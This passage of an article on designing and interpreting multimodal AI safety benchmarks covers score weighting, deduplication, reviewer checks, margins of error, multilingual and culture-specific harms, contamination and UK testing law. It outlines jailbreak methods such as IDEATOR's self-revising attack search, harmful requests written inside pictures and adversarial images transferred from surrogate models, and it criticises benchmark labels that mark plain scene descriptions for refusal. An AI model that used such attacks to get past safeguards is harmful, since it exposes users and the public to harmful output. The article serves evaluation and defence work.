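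On this average, LLaVA 1.5 leads Qwen-VL, a model of about the same size (seven billion parameters), by 6.39 to 5.97 on a ten-point scale. If the four categories are weighted equally, the two nearly tie, with 6.14 for LLaVA and 6.15 for Qwen-VL. The published lead comes from a single column, harmful requests written inside pictures, where LLaVA scored 7.14 and Qwen-VL 2.14.

Combining category scores into an overall ranking requires choosing weights, but a team can publish the category scores and recalculate the ranking with several plausible sets of weights. If the order of two models changes with the weights, the benchmark doesn't show that either is better overall.

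### Duplicates and human checks

Language models repeat themselves when they write many items. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from hand-written examples, and discarded any new question whose ROUGE score against an existing one was above 0.7. ROUGE measures how many words or word sequences two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

Such a filter can discard the wrong items. "How many cups are on the table?" and "How many plates are on the table?" share six of their seven words in the same order, so a common version of ROUGE gives them 0.86 and the filter drops one. Keeping both could show whether the model can tell cups from plates. "What number of cups can you see on the tabletop?" tests the same thing as the first question but scores only 0.35 against it, so the filter would keep it. It is safer to use the score to flag close pairs for a person to read.

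People also have to check the items that remain. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of this step. The team started with 145,440 candidate image-text pairs in ten languages. At least two people reviewed each pair for bad translations, unreadable lettering, pictures that did not fit the text and other faults, and the team kept a pair only if the reviewers agreed. It discarded 45,000 pairs, kept 100,440 and corrected 18,563 of those it kept. Only 56% of the candidates were usable as generated, even though the team used recent tools such as GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. That percentage will differ for other generators and languages, but it is risky to publish generated items after checking only a small sample.

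### Controls, fixed settings and margins of error

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, has drafted a test of resistance to attacks. It first grades a system on a standard safety test, as a control, and then measures how much worse the system does under attack. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack.

Settings need to stay the same across models, and the most important may be the instructions that come before each request. *VLSU* (Palaskar et al., 2026) changed the framing of Gemini 1.5's instructions. The share of borderline requests the model blocked fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but the share of unsafe requests it refused also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. Two models can easily differ by less than that, so a score is hard to interpret without the exact instructions.

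Shi and colleagues always took each model's most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness, and limited answers to 256 tokens. The limit reduces the computation needed for testing, but it may cut off a long answer before the harmful part or a warning.

Large benchmarks can also make margins of error look smaller than they are. Lingua-SafetyBench's 100,440 pairs consist of 10,044 pairs in ten languages. Many of its pictures also seem to come in three forms (a scene, the same idea in writing, and both together), which would leave about 6,750 separate cases. If a model handles a case badly in French, it will often handle it badly in Spanish, so the second result adds less information than a new case would. A standard formula for the effective number of items is

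$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $m$ the number of versions of each case and $\rho$ the correlation between results on versions of the same case. Eight of the ten languages together have 80,352 items. With eight versions per case and a correlation of 0.5 (invented for this example), they are worth about 17,900 independent items, and the margin of error more than doubles.

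Shi and colleagues report a failure rate of 27.05% for Gemma 3 in those eight languages, with a margin of error of 0.31 points. That margin would be right for 80,352 independent items, but each language has the same cases, so it is probably too narrow for estimating how the model would do on new ones. Comparisons between languages are less affected, because the shared difficulty of the cases cancels out.

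### Algorithms, people and models as authors

For MMDT's adversarial robustness task, Xu and colleagues combined several algorithms and obtained 2,848 prompts and 1,948 images. Judging by the published percentages, nearly half of the prompts but only one seventh of the images concern spatial relations. The prompts and the images therefore test different mixtures of skills, although both are labeled adversarial robustness.

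RTVLM's items come from people and GPT-4 and use public or generated pictures. Li and colleagues checked all of them by hand. Each item has a label for whether the model should answer, answer with caution or refuse. MMDT's results on questions about where a photograph was taken are hard to interpret, partly because those questions lack such a label. Some of RTVLM's labels are disputable. For pictures related to politics or race, even a request to describe the scene can have the label "refuse" or "answer with caution", but a blind user who wants to know what is happening in a photograph of a protest would reasonably expect a description.

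A third approach is to run a search and keep the attacks it finds as a fixed test set. IDEATOR, which Ruofan Wang and colleagues presented at ICCV 2025, has a vision-language model write requests and describe accompanying pictures for a text-to-image model to draw, then revise both after each reply. It succeeded in 94% of cases on MiniGPT-4. The same attacks succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon, so most of them transferred, at least to open models of that period.

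IDEATOR then produced VLJailbreakBench, a fixed set of 3,654 items, and tested 11 models on it. On the harder part of the set, the success rate was 46.31% for GPT-4o and 19.65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fixing the items gives every model the same test, unlike a live search. But it also removes the revisions that made the search effective, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest.

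| | Items | Source of the items | Models with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDT, adversarial robustness | 2,848 prompts, 1,948 images | Algorithms that attacked six open surrogates | 18 models of 2022 to 2024 |
| RTVLM | 5,200 | People and GPT-4 | GPT-4V and open models of 2023 |
| VLJailbreakBench | 3,654 | A vision-language model that revised its own cases | 11 models, including GPT-4o |
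| Lingua-SafetyBench | 100,440 | Earlier benchmarks, GPT-5 and a text-to-image model, then translation | Mostly small open models, up to Qwen3-VL |

### The same requests in ten languages

Shi and colleagues divide their items into image-led ones, where most of the harm is in the picture and the question sounds fairly innocent, and text-led ones, where the question is openly harmful and the picture is harmless. They also compare English and Chinese, for which developers have the most training data, with Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. The table gives the percentage of items that drew a harmful answer. For the three Qwen generations, each figure is an average over two or three model sizes.

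| Model | Image-led, English and Chinese | Image-led, other eight | Text-led, English and Chinese | Text-led, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.89 | 24.79 | 36.43 | 29.24 |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.34 | 29.18 | 49.20 | 50.50 |
| Llama-3.2 | 24.80 | 22.22 | 20.87 | 23.04 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 45.94 | 42.75 | 61.26 | 70.18 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.58 | 35.85 | 67.77 | 70.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.78 | 37.40 | 49.65 | 56.64 |
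| Qwen3-VL | 26.37 | 29.84 | 23.79 | 35.70 |

Most models appear safer in the eight other languages when the harmful content is in the picture, and less safe when it is in the text. Shi and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A model can't give a harmful answer until it understands the picture and any writing in it, and it understands these less well in languages with less training data. When it misunderstands, its answer misses the point and counts as safe, much as a text-to-image model looks safe when it fails to follow a disguised request. Text that states the harm openly is easier to understand, so weaker safety training in those languages has more effect.

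Qwen3-VL doesn't fit the first half of this pattern, since the other eight languages did worse on both kinds of item. Newer models may understand pictures well enough in those languages to produce the harmful answers that older ones missed. Qwen's average failure rate fell from 53.84% in the second generation to 46.50% and then 31.27% in the third, but its gap on text-led items grew from 2.5 points to 7.0 and then 11.9.

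The average gap between the language groups over all items depends on how the models are weighted. Shi and colleagues report 39.34% for English and Chinese and 39.96% for the other languages, a gap of 0.6 points, but their average weights each of the seven rows equally even though some rows stand for several models. Weighting each of the 11 models equally gives 38.65% and 40.53%, a gap of 1.9 points.

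These results come from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, which people can run on their own machines. They are not estimates for the large commercial systems of 2026.

### Harms that depend on the country

Translating an English benchmark keeps the English idea of harm, so regional teams wrote new cases for *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), covering Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Most cases combine a short question with an ordinary picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. The gift is physically harmless, but in Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending a funeral, so a good answer would mention this. Another case shows an e-cigarette that someone wants to pack for a trip, which is fine for most destinations but illegal for Singapore.

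Pluralis labels safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so an answer about the clock can be labeled safe but inappropriate. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) makes the related argument that single labels hide real disagreement between people from different backgrounds. Keeping an item only if all reviewers agree removes faulty items, but it also removes cases on which reviewers from Seoul and Karachi would give different but equally sensible answers. Pluralis keeps more of those cases by recruiting reviewers from the country in question, so people only need to agree within one country.

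The project is part of MLCommons' work on a multimodal safety benchmark. In March 2026, MLCommons had more than 7,000 prompts from four places and planned a first release that summer. Pluralis, published in July, has 6,448 prompts in eight languages and a first version of an automatic judge. Several of the same people led both efforts. Parrish and colleagues call Pluralis a first step, and it is better to treat it as a dataset for developing the benchmark than as a finished test for ranking models. MLCommons likewise describes its text-and-image tests as research in *Expanding AILuminate*, and its attack benchmark was still a draft release at version 0.5.

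Both projects build on the Multimodal Safety Test Suite, an earlier set of short questions with pictures. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* extends that suite with 320 translated cases and 82 pictures of Japanese subjects, and covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It scores whether a model recognises the picture separately from whether the answer is safe. Separate scoring would also help with Lingua-SafetyBench's image-led items, where a model's answer can seem safe only because it misunderstood the picture. The five models in the study differed substantially in safety.

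### How a benchmark ages

Once a team publishes its items, developers can train on them. The RTVLM paper did this with 1,600 of its own items, 400 from each category. It used GPT-4V to write good answers and trained LLaVA 1.5 on them in about half an hour. The model's score on a test sample of 100 items rose from 6.27 to 6.88.

Some of that gain is probably real, because LLaVA also improved on a separate hallucination test (from 2.30 to 2.55) and on a test of general ability (from 64.3 to 66.8). But GPT-4V both wrote the training answers and scored the results, so LLaVA may partly have learned to write in a style that GPT-4V scores highly. Li and colleagues state that no item was in both the training data and the test sample. Since the training data included all 400 of RTVLM's privacy items, the test sample can't have contained any, and the gain doesn't measure any change in how LLaVA handles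 privacy.

Training on a benchmark's items is a sensible way to fix known failures, but the score then no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar cases. Contamination can also spread when benchmarks reuse items. About 59% of Lingua-SafetyBench's image-led pairs and 34% of its text-led pairs come from earlier public sets. A developer who trained on those sets could score better on Lingua-SafetyBench without having seen it.

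Fixed attacks also become less effective when the models they were made for go out of use. MMDT's altered images lowered the performance of LLaVA, which is closely related to one of the surrogates, but barely affected unrelated models. If developers replace CLIP's encoders with others, scores on these images will rise even if the new models are just as vulnerable to a new attack. The higher scores could be mistaken for greater robustness.

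Judges also change. If the company behind a judge withdraws it, the replacement may be stricter. A team that has stored every model's outputs can rescore them with the new judge, which separates changes in the judge from changes in the models. The documentation should therefore include the outputs where it is safe to keep them, the version of every item, the exact instructions, the test dates, and the versions of the judge and the models.

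### Private items and new editions

Keeping items private prevents direct training on them. Developers then submit their models, or give the benchmark's maker access, and receive only scores. But outsiders can't check the items. Most of MMDT's faults are visible only because Xu and colleagues published examples and detailed tables. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of items and keep the rest private.

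A private set still needs renewal because its attacks also become outdated. Benchmarks made by algorithms are easier to renew. A team could rerun MMDT's procedures with newer surrogates to get new prompts and images without starting from scratch, although people would have to check the results again.

The difficulty is that scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. Suppose model A scored 70% on the first edition and model B scored 62% on the second. B may be worse, or the second edition may be harder. If three older models took both editions and averaged 65% on the first and 53% on the second, the second is about 12 points harder for them. The team can use this to estimate what A would have scored:

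$$\hat{A}_2 = A_1 + (M_2 - M_1) = 70 + (53 - 65) = 58$$

where $A_1$ is A's score on the first edition and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the older models' averages on the two editions. On this estimate, B is four points ahead.

The correction assumes that the second edition is harder by the same amount for every model. New attacks may break that assumption, because they tend to be more effective against models that resemble the new surrogates. Companies also withdraw old models, which then can't be tested on a later edition. The team should therefore use some of the same items in both editions and compare A and B directly on those. There have to be enough shared items, since a score based on 100 of them has a margin of error of around nine points. They also have to stay private, or B's developer could train on them.

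Unless they share test items, even similar tests give results that can't be reconciled. When requests are written inside a picture, Llama-3.2 gives harmful answers 33.1% of the time in MMDT and 22.3% in Lingua-SafetyBench. The requests, languages, settings and judges all differ, and the model size may differ too.

### Limits on making and releasing items

A collection of successful attacks can also help people who want harmful output. Gated access, where researchers apply and agree to conditions, reduces this risk but slows independent checks. The case for gating is strongest for optimised attacks that still work on deployed models, and weak for harmless items such as a photograph of a tennis racket without a ball, which tests whether a model reports a ball anyway. A team can decide item by item instead of gating or publishing the whole set.

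Human checks can harm reviewers, because they have to look at the material. If two people reviewed each of Lingua-SafetyBench's 145,440 candidates, reviewers made at least 290,000 judgments, many of them about violent, sexual or hateful content. For this reason, Adversarial Nibbler had professional raters check submissions. Participants still saw the pictures that their own prompts produced, but they didn't have to review other people's. A team can also let automatic tools remove broken items first, blur pictures until a reviewer needs the detail, and limit how much of this work one person does. RTVLM avoids a different harm, exposing real people, by using generated faces for the private individuals in its questions.

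Some images are illegal to create even in a test. In the UK, these include sexual images of children. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025) acknowledges that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce such images, or put them at significant legal risk if they tried. The same applied to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Developers therefore couldn't verify that their safeguards worked.

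The UK government proposed a defence for authorised testers as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, and the government's factsheet of 11 May confirms that the Act includes the defence. But testers need an authorisation before they start, and the Secretary of State can only grant one after making regulations, which need Parliament's approval. The regulations can set fees and conditions, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

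Even an authorised tester couldn't publish the images for others to check, only rates and a description of the method, so the public would have to trust the tester's judgment more than in any other category. Teams without authorisation have to leave the category out of their tests and should say so next to the overall safety score, because readers may otherwise assume the score covers it.
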